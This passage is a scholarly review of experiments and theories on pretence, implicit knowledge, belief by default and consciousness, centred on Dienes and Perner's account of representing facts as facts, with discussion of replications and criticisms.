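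Nichols and Stich explain joint pretence without assuming that the child has the concept PRETEND. On their account, the child understands that her mother's behaviour would make sense if the banana were a telephone. This is a fact about behaviour, which the child can grasp without attributing any state of mind to her mother.

Friedman and Leslie criticise this proposal without reporting a new experiment. They argue that the description includes behaviour that isn't pretence. A mother who draws with charcoal behaves in a way that would be appropriate if the charcoal were a crayon, but she isn't pretending. The description also leaves out ordinary pretend games. A child who pushes a pencil across the table and says "vroom" is pretending that it is a car, but nobody treats a real car like that. Pretenders' smiles and exaggerated gestures don't help the proposal, since they make the behaviour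 even less like the real thing.

Two experiments with children support different conclusions. In *Young Children's Conceptualization of Pretense* (1993), the psychologist Angeline Lillard told children about a troll who hops like a kangaroo but knows nothing about kangaroos. An adult would say he can't be pretending to be a kangaroo, but most of the four-year-olds and many of the five-year-olds said he was. They seem to have judged by his hopping and ignored what was in his mind.

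Hannes Rakoczy, Michael Tomasello and Tricia Striano found more understanding at a younger age in *Young Children Know That Trying Is Not Pretending* (2004). An adult made nearly the same movements in two ways, once as if trying to do something and failing, and once playfully. On their own turn, three-year-olds did the real action or tried to after the failed attempt, but only pretended after the playful version. Children of 26 months did so to some degree. In a further study, the children went beyond copying and responded to pretence with fitting pretence of their own, and to failed attempts with real use of a tool. Both performances looked like the action without achieving it, so a child who understood pretence only as "behaving as if" should have had trouble telling them apart.

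The two results are compatible if young children understand pretending as a special kind of activity, different from trying, but don't yet know that it depends on what the pretender has in mind. That would fit Friedman and Leslie's claim that a child can have the concept PRETEND without knowing that pretending is a mental state. It would fit equally well with a theory on which the child recognises a kind of game. Lillard's question was also harder, because the children in her study had to let a verbal statement about the troll's ignorance overrule what they could see him doing.

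In *The pretense debate*, Stich and Tarzia (2015) concede that Friedman and Leslie's objections defeat the earlier account, and they propose such a game. They compare pretending with imitating a video clip. A player who watches a fire engine on the screen may push a toy truck across the floor and wail like a siren, and an onlooker can see what she is doing without considering her thoughts. In pretence, the possible-world box replaces the screen. The player creates events that resemble the imagined ones in some noticeable way, and the onlooker imagines a similar scene and notices the resemblance. On this account, the pencil counts as a car because its movement and the "vroom" resemble a car driving along.

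Stich and Tarzia also think that Leslie's theory explains too little. The thought "Mummy PRETENDS that the banana is a telephone" doesn't by itself explain how a child knows how to join in or why she wants to. Friedman and Leslie say that when a child has such a thought about herself, it also works partly as a command to the system that plans actions. This answers the point about motivation but leaves open how the child works out what to do.

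A critic might object that a player of this game has to know that the events are only imagined. Stich and Tarzia reply in a footnote that she doesn't even need the concept of imagination. On their account, she believes that certain events are happening *there*, in an accessible part of her mind, and she wants to produce something similar *here*. This avoids crediting a toddler with a theory of the mind, but "there" functions much like a marker for fiction. If she believed the events were happening here, she would think she already had a telephone and wouldn't need the banana. So she believes the telephone is somewhere other than her actual surroundings. That is close to what Perner and Dienes mean by marking a context inside the belief box, even if she couldn't say that the telephone is not a fact.

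## Acting on information that one does not take to be a fact

A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone acts on a thought that she knows is untrue. By contrast, people in some experiments on perception and learning act on correct information that they wouldn't assert. Their representation might lack predication, and so not attribute a property to any particular thing or event. Or it might lack only factuality, attributing the property without representing this as a fact. Either gap would keep a person from asserting the information, so the two are hard to tell apart.

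### Masked words

In the experiment with the flashed word "butter", the request for dairy products is an indirect test because it doesn't mention the flash, unlike a direct test such as "Which word did I just flash?" The psychologist Anthony Marcel used a different indirect test. A word such as "doctor" or "table" appears for perhaps 10 milliseconds before a pattern covers it, so people don't notice the word. They then decide whether a string of letters, such as "nurse" or "nurge", is a word. People recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "table".

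Dienes and Perner argue that the bare property "doctor" is enough for this effect, because it can activate medical words without the mind registering that any word appeared. To answer the direct question sincerely, however, people have to represent the event as a fact.

Allowing people to guess in effect turns the direct test into an indirect one, and helpful people may guess even without permission. So a correct answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the person knows a word was there.

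The main rival explanation is that people see the word faintly but then forget it or don't trust their impression enough to report it. The indirect test would then be more sensitive than the direct one. Experimenters can check this by also showing the word clearly. If the direct test does better than the indirect test when the word is clearly visible, but worse when it is masked, a general difference in sensitivity doesn't explain the result.

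An experiment by James Debner and Larry Jacoby makes it less plausible that people faintly see very briefly flashed words. They flashed a word, then showed people the beginning of a word and asked them to complete it with anything *except* the flashed word. Dienes and Perner report that, compared with no flash at all, people gave the forbidden word less often after longer flashes but more often after very brief ones. Someone who had faintly seen the word should have tended to avoid it. Caution could still explain part of the result, since people may differ in how sure they must be before ruling a word out.

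Some evidence suggests that these representations lack predication. Marcel found that people needed a longer interval between word and mask to judge whether a word had appeared at all than to judge which words resembled it in form or meaning. Dienes and Perner can explain this surprising result. To say that there was a word, a person has to attribute something to the event on the screen, but a bare property can influence a choice between words without being attributed to anything. Later attempts to replicate the finding only partly succeeded. Dienes and Perner suggest that this may be because some researchers asked a different question, such as which of four colour words had appeared, which people can answer using a bare property. The suggestion is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results.

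They also mention that researchers have found it difficult to show that people understand combinations of masked words, although single masked words have an effect. Understanding a combination may require predication. If masked words produce only representations of bare properties, there is no proposition to represent as a fact. The experiments would then support the lowest level of Dienes and Perner's hierarchy but provide little evidence about a mind that represents a proposition but not that it is a fact.

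### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when an experimenter makes them choose, they can reliably indicate, for instance, whether a shape in that area is a square or a circle. Letting people guess helps here too. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues told a patient that he wouldn't be able to see the light they were about to show him, and asked him to guess where it was and point to it anyway. According to Dienes and Perner, this instruction helped Weiskrantz's group get more convincing results than an earlier group had.

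Marcel later studied a patient known as G.Y., who had to detect changes in illumination in his blind field. G.Y. did better when he responded quickly than after a delay of two or eight seconds, and better when he blinked than when he said yes or no. He also did better when Marcel invited him to guess than when Marcel asked for a firm judgement.

The effect of guessing is the most informative because it indicates whether guessing merely made G.Y. less cautious or gave him access to better information. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials with a change in the light and 100 without, a patient asked for a firm judgement says "yes" on 50 of the trials with a change and 30 of the others. If he is just being cautious, permission to guess should make him say "yes" more often on both, perhaps on 70 and 50. If it gives him access to better information, the numbers might instead be 65 and 20. G.Y.'s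 results fit the second explanation, since he detected more of the changes and raised fewer false alarms when guessing.

Dienes and Perner conclude that G.Y.'s visual system produced the representation "illumination change" without any information about whether a change had occurred or on which trial. He therefore did not represent the change as a fact he was unsure about. The representation could influence a guess but was no use for a judgement.

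People who think blindsight is just poor conscious vision can't explain this result by caution alone, but they can point out that an invitation to guess may also change how a person approaches the task. When asked for a firm judgement, G.Y. may have looked for a clear visual experience, found none, and ignored a faint one that would have helped him. Marcel found the same pattern in people with normal vision when the changes were barely detectable, which fits this explanation about as well as it fits Dienes and Perner's.

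Even if they are right, G.Y. may have lacked more than factuality. A representation that doesn't indicate which trial it concerns doesn't attribute the change to any particular event, so it lacks predication too.

### Pointing at a dot and touching it

In an experiment by the vision scientist Bruce Bridgeman, people saw a dot inside a rectangular frame. The dot stayed still, but when the frame moved, the dot seemed to move in the opposite direction. Then the display vanished, and people had to indicate where the dot had last been. All of them got it wrong when they answered in words, by choosing one of five marked positions, but half were quite accurate when they pointed.

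Dienes and Perner thought that the results for pointing were mixed because pointing can be either a movement towards a target or a way of stating where something is. They predicted that nobody would show the illusion if told to *touch* the dot. Bridgeman told them that he had tried this and they were right. He also told them that after an eight-second delay, everybody made the same mistake with their hands as in their verbal answers.

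On their reading, the part of the visual system that guides the hand deals only with the here and now. It doesn't distinguish facts from non-facts or the present from the past, so it can't keep a record of where something used to be. People in this experiment sincerely assert something incompatible with the information that guides their hand, whereas people in the masked-word experiments typically have no opinion about the word.

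This makes the dot a better candidate for a case where factuality is missing, but Dienes and Perner leave open whether predication is missing as well. They suggest that the visual system may only need to combine "dot" with a position to follow a single dot. It would have to attribute each feature to the right place if it also had to keep track of a second object's position. They knew of no experiment that tested this.

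Alternatively, the hand and the verbal answer may rely on the same distorted information, as some vision researchers have argued. If the frame shifts a person's sense of where straight ahead is, the person will misreport the dot's position. But a hand guided by the same shifted sense can still land on the dot, because the two errors cancel out. In that case, the person would not be using any information that they don't accept.

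### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

In 1967, Arthur Reber introduced what is now the most common experiment on implicit learning. He generated strings of letters from an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letters may follow which, and asked people to memorise some of them. In the standard version, the experimenter then tells participants that the strings followed complex rules, but not what the rules were, and asks them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Dienes and Perner report that Reber's participants got 69% right, where chance would be 50%, and that about 65% is typical. Yet participants are bad at explaining their choices.

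They may have learned something simple, such as which pairs of letters occurred. A sceptic can add that people often know more than they recall when asked an open question. But simple knowledge can still be implicit. A network that has learned that T can follow M may just have a connection through which M activates T. This connection doesn't explicitly represent that the rule holds, let alone that it is a fact about these strings.

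In 1995, Dienes and colleagues tested whether people can choose when to use such knowledge. Participants spent seven minutes memorising strings from one grammar, then seven minutes on strings from another that used the same six letters. One third of the test strings followed only the first grammar (for example, XMXRTVTM), one third followed only the second (XMVRXRM), and the rest followed neither (XMTVVXRM). The experimenters asked half of the participants to pick strings that fit the first grammar and the other half to pick those that fit the second. Participants did as well as people usually do with one grammar, and showed no tendency to accept strings from the grammar they were supposed to ignore.

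This suggests that participants attributed each set of rules to a particular grammar, which requires predication. But they also did substantially better than chance on strings where they believed they were guessing. Dienes and Perner explain this by proposing that people may represent the rules as belonging to the first grammar without representing that the rules are facts or that they know them. This experiment comes closer than any other with adults to separating factuality from predication.

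Dienes and Perner acknowledge, however, that people could choose between grammars without predication. People may have stored the letter patterns together with the time when they learned them. Thinking back to the first seven minutes would then bring back the first set of patterns by association, even if people had no representation of a grammar. One version of this idea is that people choose the strings that feel familiar. Axel Buchner found evidence against that version: people's judgements about strings were unrelated to how quickly they could identify them.

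The result was different in a task where people learned to press buttons in an order that followed hidden rules. When the experimenters then asked them to press in an order that broke the rules, they still tended to follow the rules. It seems they couldn't pick out what they had learned in order to set it aside, which suggests that predication was missing. So implicit learning may not always leave out the same thing.

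### Confidence and guessing

Researchers who want to know whether people recognise their own knowledge often ask them to rate their confidence after each answer, for example from "guess" to "know". Under the guessing criterion, researchers check only the answers that people called guesses. If more of these are correct than chance would produce, people used information that they didn't count as knowledge. Under the zero-correlation criterion, researchers compare people's confidence in correct and incorrect answers. If people are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, they can't tell when they know something.

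This comparison makes sense only if people have better information about some strings than about others. Someone who always applied the same partly correct rule would be equally sure of her right and wrong answers, even if she could state the rule. So it matters that people sort some strings the same way each time they see them but change their minds about others, and that they are more consistent about strings they tend to get right. People already treat some strings as better known in how they sort them, and Dienes and Perner ask whether they also represent this difference.

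Results are mixed on whether people's confidence is related to their accuracy. Chan found in 1992 that people who had only memorised strings were as confident when wrong as when right, while the confidence of people who had searched for rules was strongly related to their accuracy. Manza and Reber, using different strings, found that people who had only memorised them were more confident in their correct answers. Dienes and colleagues found little relation between confidence and accuracy, mainly when the strings were longer than three letters and people saw them one at a time.

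One objection is that people may say "guess" when they have a hunch that they don't want to defend. They would then be aware of some knowledge but cautious about reporting it. The guessing criterion is vulnerable to this objection because it depends on what people mean by "guess". The zero-correlation criterion is less vulnerable, since a cautious person should still rate weak hunches lower than strong ones. It would fail if someone were so cautious that nearly all their ratings were at the bottom of the scale, or if there were too few answers to detect a relation between confidence and accuracy.

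A better reply to the objection comes from another part of the 1995 study, in which people had to produce random numbers while they sorted strings. The extra task reduced the accuracy of their confident answers to below that of their guesses, but didn't affect the guesses. If guesses rested on a weaker form of the same knowledge, the task should have harmed them too. It is more likely that people arrive at the two sorts of answer in different ways.

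Allwood, Granhag and Johansson obtained the usual signs of implicit knowledge in a short experiment. In another, with more training and more test strings, people's confidence matched their accuracy, and when they said they were guessing, they performed at chance. Yet the experimenters suspected that the knowledge itself hadn't fundamentally changed. Dienes and Perner answer that people might come to know whether *this string* is grammatical and still have no access to the rules. People might also have judged how confident to be from how quickly an answer came to them.

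This distinction also matters for factuality. A participant who says "grammatical, but I'm guessing" has in mind the proposition that the string is grammatical and treats it as a possibility. As Dienes and Perner put it, the knowledge is conscious as a guess but not as knowledge. So the participant represents the proposition's status but rates it too low. If factuality is implicit anywhere here, it must be in the rules.

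When people give confidence ratings, they also judge their own knowledge, which is a higher-order judgment than judging what is a fact. Dienes and Perner can say that anyone who represents something as a fact can infer that they know it, so a sincere claim to be guessing is evidence that they don't represent it as a fact. That is reasonable as long as people do make this inference when they give a rating.

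### Children who look one way and answer another

Wendy Clements and Perner (1994) gave children of about three a false-belief task, a story in which a character comes back for an object without knowing that it has been moved. Many children say that he will go to where the object is now. But Clements and Perner found that most of them *looked* at where he had left it, as if they expected him to appear there. Children did this from the age of 2 years and 11 months, about a year before they could say the right answer.

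In a later experiment, children had to put down a welcome mat for the character. Those who did this spontaneously tended to put it at the empty location, where he would mistakenly go. Those who hesitated and needed prompting put it where the object was.

Dienes and Perner think the children lack predication. Children have seen many people look for things where they left them, so the story calls up "character at the old place", much as the start of a familiar tune calls up the rest. This can direct a child's eyes even if she has no representation that *this* character will go there *now*. Clements tested the idea with a story in which the character leaves the object in one place and asks a friend to move it to another, but the friend forgets. People usually look for a thing where they left it or where they told somebody to put it, so in this story the child's past experience suggests both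 places. As expected, fewer children looked at the correct place, while their spoken answers hardly changed.

In experiments published in 2001, Ted Ruffman and colleagues tested whether the children who looked at the empty location thought the character might go there but considered the other place more likely. They let children bet counters on where the character would appear. An unsure child should have divided her counters, but children bet heavily on the place they named, even when they had looked at the other one. So they don't seem to have treated the place they looked at as even a possibility. The bets don't distinguish between the two gaps, though, because a child would probably bet the same way whether her expectation was attached to no particular event or was attached to this one but not represented as a fact.

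It is also unclear what information guided the looks. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* discusses a study that combined looking, moving the mat and answering, and compared a mistaken character with one who knew where the object was. Children's looks and mat-moving distinguished the two characters correctly more often than they reversed them. However, 24 of 47 children moved the mat to the full box for both characters. Those who distinguished them may have followed a simple rule, such as that people know what they have seen. Dienes and Perner's account can accommodate this, since it requires only that some information about the character guides where a child looks but not what the child answers.

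### Attempts to replicate the looking results

In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that even two-year-olds look in advance to where a mistaken person will reach. Several other groups failed to find this. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports a preregistered study of 160 children aged 24 to 26 months, which involved two of the original researchers and followed the original procedure as closely as possible. Of the children with usable data, only 54% looked to the correct side on a trial that didn't require them to consider anyone's belief, close to the 50% expected by chance. If children don't anticipate even a simple action in this task, the task can't measure whether they take false beliefs into account.

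Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), a much larger collaboration of many laboratories, developed a new task in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. They began with the simpler question of whether people distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who doesn't. The eye movements of 703 adults clearly differed between the two cases. Those of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated actions from a person's goal. The researchers don't know whether toddlers lack the ability or the task failed to reveal it. The results don't concern false beliefs, and they were still an unrefereed preprint in early 2026.

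However, looking measures can work at roughly this age. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports a study in which 27-month-olds distinguished "know" from "think" and preferred the speaker who was certain. Children usually can't show this in words until they are four or five.

There is now little reason to be confident that two-year-olds anticipate what a mistaken person will do. The evidence from three-year-olds is less affected, because neither of these large studies tested children of that age or compared their looks with their answers. But that evidence comes largely from Perner, Ruffman and their colleagues, and it relies on a kind of measurement that has often given unstable results. So for now, the studies of children provide weaker evidence than the studies of adults who completed words or learned grammars.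 A large study that recorded looks, answers and bets in the same three-year-olds could change that.

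## Taking a claim or a guess for a fact by default

In most of the experiments on masked words and hidden rules, people had correct information that they wouldn't assert. But people also sometimes rely on something they have only heard or guessed, because nothing in their minds marks it as doubtful.

Dienes and Perner think taking information as fact by default is fairly safe with perception but not with language. They follow the psychologist James Gibson, who emphasised that vision is highly reliable under normal circumstances. Apart from a few illusions, people can take what they see at face value. If they did the same with everything they heard, their beliefs would be very unstable. Suppose one colleague says the meeting is at two and another says it is at three. A listener who took each claim as fact would expect the meeting at two, then at three, and would never notice that the colleagues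 disagree.

Dienes and Perner argue that hearers have to understand a claim without yet taking it as true, check it against what else they know, and only then accept it. Until then, the hearer needs a way to distinguish "is a fact" from "not yet clear", and therefore has to represent factuality explicitly. A careful hearer would need this, but the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people's minds work differently.

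### Three ways to tag a library

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) present the disagreement as one between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that people can hold an idea in mind without taking a view on it, and then judge it true or false. Spinoza thought that people accept every idea as they understand it, and reject some afterwards with extra effort.

Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library where the librarian puts coloured tags on books to separate fiction from nonfiction. She could tag both kinds, or save work by tagging only one. Suppose *The War of the Worlds* and Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents* arrive, and the librarian has to leave before opening either. Her tagging scheme then determines how she treats the two untagged books.

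| What the librarian tags | The unread novel | The unread book by Freud |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction and nonfiction | Not yet classified | Not yet classified |
| Only fiction | Nonfiction (wrong) | Nonfiction |
| Only nonfiction | Fiction | Fiction (wrong) |

Gilbert and colleagues attribute the scheme that tags both fiction and nonfiction to Descartes, and the scheme that tags only fiction to Spinoza. Tagging only fiction saves a lot of work when a library has little fiction, but a reader may mistake a novel that hasn't been tagged for fact. Tagging only nonfiction would suit someone who expects mostly falsehoods, such as a listener at a propaganda speech.

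These results also depend on how the librarian treats untagged books, which count as unclassified only if she treats them that way. If she tagged both fiction and nonfiction but lent out every untagged book as nonfiction, she would make the same mistake with the novel as a librarian who tagged only fiction. The default is in how she treats an untagged book, and it doesn't need to be written on the book.

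If the librarian has time to read everything, all three schemes give the same answers. Gilbert and colleagues therefore needed to interrupt people.

### Invented words and smiling faces

In their first experiment, 35 students believed they were learning Hopi words. The words were nonsense, so nobody could judge the statements from prior knowledge. Each student read 28 statements, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. On most trials, the word "true" or "false" then appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. Afterwards, the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

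The interruption did not reliably change how often students identified true statements correctly (55% without it, 58% with it), but it lowered the figure for false statements from 55% to 35%. Students called 21% of the uninterrupted false statements true, compared with 33% of the interrupted ones. One would expect this if students had accepted each statement on reading it and the tone had kept them from changing its status.

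The students might also have forgotten the labels and guessed "true" when unsure. But Gilbert and colleagues also tested them on statements they had never seen. When students mistook these for old ones, they called them false more often than true, so they had no general habit of guessing "true". They also didn't hesitate longer over the interrupted statements. But the experiment was small. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, and the rise from 21% to 33% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

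A second experiment tested whether people can prepare to disbelieve. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned, before or after each face appeared, whether the man's happiness was real. An interruption reduced correct answers about insincere smiles from 65% to 35% but again did not reduce those about sincere ones. A warning beforehand didn't seem to help, and Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to start from disbelief. The evidence for this is weak, because only 18 participants provided usable data and each saw just one interrupted insincere smile with an advance warning. A moderate benefit from the warning could easily have gone unnoticed.

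In the third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, for example that it has white fur. Later they sometimes had to speed-read a sentence, such as "Glarks have brown fur", without judging whether it was true, and then judged it about ten seconds later. Speed-reading raised their accuracy on true sentences from 92% to 96% and lowered it on false ones from 83% to 76%. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that reading a sentence without judging it leaves a representation of it as true.

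People tend to take familiar statements for true ones, and a sentence they have just read also feels familiar. Gilbert and colleagues can answer that students did better the second time they saw a false sentence if they had judged it the first time instead of speed-reading it, although it was just as familiar. However, students who had judged the sentence could also remember their verdict. Those who had only speed-read it had no verdict to remember, so familiarity may still have misled them.

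Gilbert and colleagues agree with Dienes and Perner that it makes sense to trust one's eyes before checking, but doubt that language is so different. Hearing "There's a charging rhinoceros!" may affect a listener much as seeing the animal would, especially if the system for understanding speech evolved from the one for perception.

### Crime reports

*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested whether false claims also affect decisions. Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports that scrolled across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime sound more serious than it was and the other less serious. While the false statements went by, half the participants also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button at every 5.

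According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, participants who could concentrate recommended an average prison term of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. For distracted participants, the averages were 11.15 and 5.83 years, a nearly twofold difference, although the experimenters had printed the false statements in red to show that they were false. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read about. The paper concludes that understanding a claim includes believing it at first.

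The crime reports bear more directly on belief than the Hopi words do, because people used the false information to decide on a prison sentence. But they chose the sentence at the end of the experiment, so we can't tell from it what happened in the first second of reading.

Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, repeated the experiment in French with recorded voices. One speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones, while distracted participants had to count the forms of the verb *avoir*. The 74 participants in the analysis judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made his crime sound worse, even though they knew which speaker to ignore. Distraction did not increase this effect, though it worsened memory for both true and false statements.

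A second version with 43 participants, which used coloured text and digits and was closer to the original, had the same result. But its distracted participants got the digit task right on only 18% of trials, so some of them may have largely given up on it.

These experiments confirm that false claims sway people, but they weaken Gilbert's explanation. If false claims swayed people because distraction left them no time to reject the claims, people who can concentrate should be mostly unaffected. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that familiarity may be partly responsible. Someone may correctly reject a claim on hearing it, later forget who said it, and use it because it sounds familiar. In the library analogy, the novel had a tag but the tag fell off. The person would then treat the claim as a fact by default when using it, despite not having believed it when they heard it.

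### Can people suspend belief?

Other psychologists have tried to show that people can understand a claim without accepting it. Uri Hasson and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells a reader almost nothing, while learning that a certain person does not own a television tells the reader something worth remembering. When learning that a statement was false was informative in this way, interrupting people did not make them more likely to remember the statement as true. This is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's theory, because if understanding includes acceptance, it shouldn't matter how much the denial of a statement would tell us.

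In 2013, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder tested whether people tag only false statements in memory. Participants read trivia from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half of the time. If people tag only falsehoods, the tags should help them remember which statements came from the source that was always wrong. But participants remembered the source equally well whether it was always right or always wrong, as expected if they tagged both true and false statements. This is evidence about what people store, but it doesn't show whether they briefly accepted a statement before storing it.

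Pantazi and colleagues object that many studies in this field, including these two, present unrelated statements in a list. In their fourth experiment, lists led to a much weaker bias towards truth than connected stories did. The objection is fair for everyday life, where claims usually come in a story. But it can't explain why the results conflict, since Gilbert's Hopi statements were also presented in a list.

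The plausibility of the statements may be a better explanation. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. People mistook false claims for true more often than true claims for false when the claims were plausible, and the reverse when they were implausible. A defender of Spinoza could say that people accept an implausible claim for an instant and reject it before anyone can interrupt them, which may be so, but such brief acceptance would not affect anything these experiments measure.

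It seems, then, that people don't have to believe whatever they understand, and that what they do with an unmarked claim depends on what else they know. This weaker conclusion still matters for the theory of factuality, because people given the crime reports used claims as premises although they had no reason to think them true and had been able to see or hear that they were false. Something other than an explicit record that the claims were facts must have made them do so.

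This is also consistent with Dienes and Perner's claim that a hearer needs to distinguish what is a fact from what is not yet clear, since people who fail to maintain the distinction make the errors one would expect. A mind that takes claims as facts by default can still have markers. The participants who remembered that a statement was false had a marker for it, while the simplest kind of mind Perner describes would have had none.

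### One guess in place of two possibilities

A guess can be taken for a fact by default in a similar way. Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020) that young children do this when more than one thing could be true. Suppose a child knows that a sticker is in one of two cups but hasn't seen which. An adult thinks it might be in either cup. According to Leahy and Carey, a child of two or three typically imagines it in one of them, say the left, and takes it to be there. She relies on the guess because she lacks a marker for "merely possible" that would stop her, not because she has labeled it a fact.

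Some of the evidence comes from hiding games that Shilpa Mody and Carey reported in 2016. In one, an experimenter hides one sticker in a cup that stands alone and another in one of a pair of cups. The child may open one cup. The single cup certainly contains a sticker, so anyone who understands the situation should choose it every time. A child who picks at random will choose it a third of the time. A child who thinks as Leahy and Carey suppose guesses which cup of the pair holds the second sticker and takes the guess for a fact. She then treats two cups as certain to contain a sticker, so she should choose the single cup about half of the time. Children of two and a half choose it roughly half of the time, and three-year-olds choose it in about 60% of trials.

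The 60% is too low for children who understand the choice and a little high for children who treat every guess as a fact. Perhaps some three-year-olds understand the choice and others don't, or the same child understands it only some of the time.

Mody and Carey also used four cups, in two pairs, with one sticker in each pair. The experimenter showed that one cup was empty, which meant that its partner must contain a sticker. Children from the age of three chose this partner more often than chance would predict, while children of two and a half did not. Mody and Carey took the older children's success as a sign of logical reasoning (the sticker is in A or B, it isn't in A, so it is in B). But a child who replaces each uncertainty with a guess would also choose the partner more often than chance. After seeing the empty cup, she would take one sticker to be in its partner and the other to be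 in one particular cup of the untouched pair. She would then choose the partner half of the time, compared with a third for a child who merely avoided the empty cup. Success above chance is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning about possibilities than Mody and Carey took it to be.

Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf made the task simpler in 2016. They dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so it could come out of either of two openings at the bottom. The sensible thing is to hold a hand under each. Most four-year-olds did this from the first trial, but two-year-olds usually covered only one opening, as did the eight chimpanzees and orangutans in the study.

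A child who has imagined the reward coming out on the left, and takes this to be what will happen, would be expected to cover only that opening. A child who knows that the reward could come out of either opening might also cover only one, as a bet, just as a person who puts money on red at roulette knows that black is possible. But it would be odd for such a child to leave one hand idle, because covering the second opening requires no sacrifice, whereas a second bet at roulette costs money.

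A child may see both possibilities and still fail to make a plan that covers them. Esra Nur Turan-Küçük and Melissa Kibbe argued in 2024 that three-year-olds are limited mainly by how they represent possible plans, and much less by how they represent possible events. If they are right, the tube task measures planning, and a child who covers one opening may well know that the reward could come out of the other. This explanation fits the three-cup game less well, because the child only has to open one cup and has no second action to coordinate. For that game, a critic would more likely say that young children enjoy trying the uncertain cups, or that they lose track of two hidings at once.

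The evidence on apes has also become less clear since the tube experiment. In a 2023 study by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees could keep two pieces of food if they protected them from a human competitor. They protected both pieces more often when the competitor might go for either than when it was clear which one he would try to take. An animal that treated one guess as a fact would have had no reason to protect both.

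Still, a chimpanzee could protect both pieces without thinking of either theft as merely possible. It might separately expect the competitor at the left piece and at the right one, and respond to both expectations with the same protective movement. It would then be treating two incompatible guesses as facts. To rule this out, an experimenter would need a situation in which an animal with both expectations would act differently from one that thought "one or the other, but not both". For example, the animal might have just enough material to block one attack completely or to slow down both.

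## Consciousness and telling perception from imagination

People swayed by a false crime report use a claim as a fact without labelling it as one. In ordinary waking life, people can usually identify what they know as knowledge. Someone looking at a ripe banana can say that it is yellow and that they know this because they can see it. Dienes and Perner think that knowledge is conscious when a person can identify it as knowledge in this way, and that representing a fact as a fact is most of what this requires.

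### Thoughts about one's own states

Dienes and Perner rely on the higher-order thought theory of consciousness, according to which a person is conscious of a fact only if they can represent the mental state by which they know it. They trace the idea back at least to John Locke, who described consciousness as perceiving what goes on in one's own mind. Among modern philosophers, David Armstrong thought of this awareness as a kind of inner perception, while David Rosenthal thinks it is a thought. Peter Carruthers requires only that the person be able to form a thought about the state. Dienes and Perner concentrate on his version in their original article because it doesn't require an extra thought every time someone sees or hears something.

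They support the theory by observing that nobody could sincerely claim to be conscious that a banana is yellow and yet have no idea whether they see the banana, have heard about it or just know its colour. Two commentators, Zelazo and Frye, found this observation almost tautological but did not find the general principle compelling. One reason for doubt is that anyone who makes such a claim is already thinking about their own mind, so the observation may show only what people can work out once the subject comes up. This is a problem for versions of the theory that require the thought about one's own mind to be present all along, but less of a problem for Carruthers, who requires only the ability to form it.

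The theory may also leave out what the philosopher Ned Block calls phenomenal consciousness, the subjective feel of an experience, such as how yellow looks. Dienes and Perner mostly set this aside and use "conscious" as cognitive psychologists usually do, for knowledge that people have available to them rather than knowledge they are surprised to discover from their own behavior.

In their later chapter on metacognition, Dienes and Perner discuss Rosenthal's version, which separates being conscious *of* something from being in a conscious state. Suppose an experimenter flashes either "butter" or "grass", and a participant can afterwards pick the right word more often than chance. The participant saw the word, so in one sense they were conscious of it. But their seeing was a conscious state only if they were also conscious of seeing, which requires a thought such as "I see that the word is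 'butter'".

This second thought is conscious only if the participant has a third thought about it. Dienes and Perner suppose that whatever produces thoughts about seeing also produces thoughts about those thoughts. That would explain why people who are conscious of a fact can normally say how they are conscious of it.

Unconscious knowledge can lead to a conscious experience of a different kind. People who have seen an unfamiliar shape may like it more when they see it again, even if they don't remember seeing it before. On Perner and Dienes's account, the liking is conscious because the person can think "I like this shape". But that thought isn't about the earlier encounter, and what the person learned from that encounter stays unconscious.

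### From "it is a fact" to "I know"

To think "I know that the banana is yellow", a person has to represent the banana's being yellow as a fact. Dienes and Perner argue that this is often nearly enough. They borrow what the philosopher Robert Gordon called an ascent routine, a step from "It is a fact that p" to "I know that p". The person only has to consider how things are and put "I know that" in front, without inspecting their own mind. The step seems safe because, from a person's own point of view, what is a fact and what they know are the same. It would be very odd to say "It is a fact that the banana is yellow, but I have no idea whether it is".

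If the step works, a mind that represents facts as facts needs little more to be conscious of them, at least on Carruthers's version of the theory. Dienes and Perner write that explicit factuality "might be sufficient", but that other conditions may apply, such as the representation having to be in short-term memory.

The ascent routine gives Dienes and Perner a further reason to resist the rule suggested by Nichols and Uller, which adds "it is a fact that p" to any p that a thinker believes. A creature with both rules could go from any belief to "I know that p". All its beliefs would then be potentially conscious, and its factuality-implicit knowledge could easily be made fully explicit. So Dienes and Perner need the step to "it is a fact that p" to be a real achievement, even though the next step, to "I know that p", is almost automatic.

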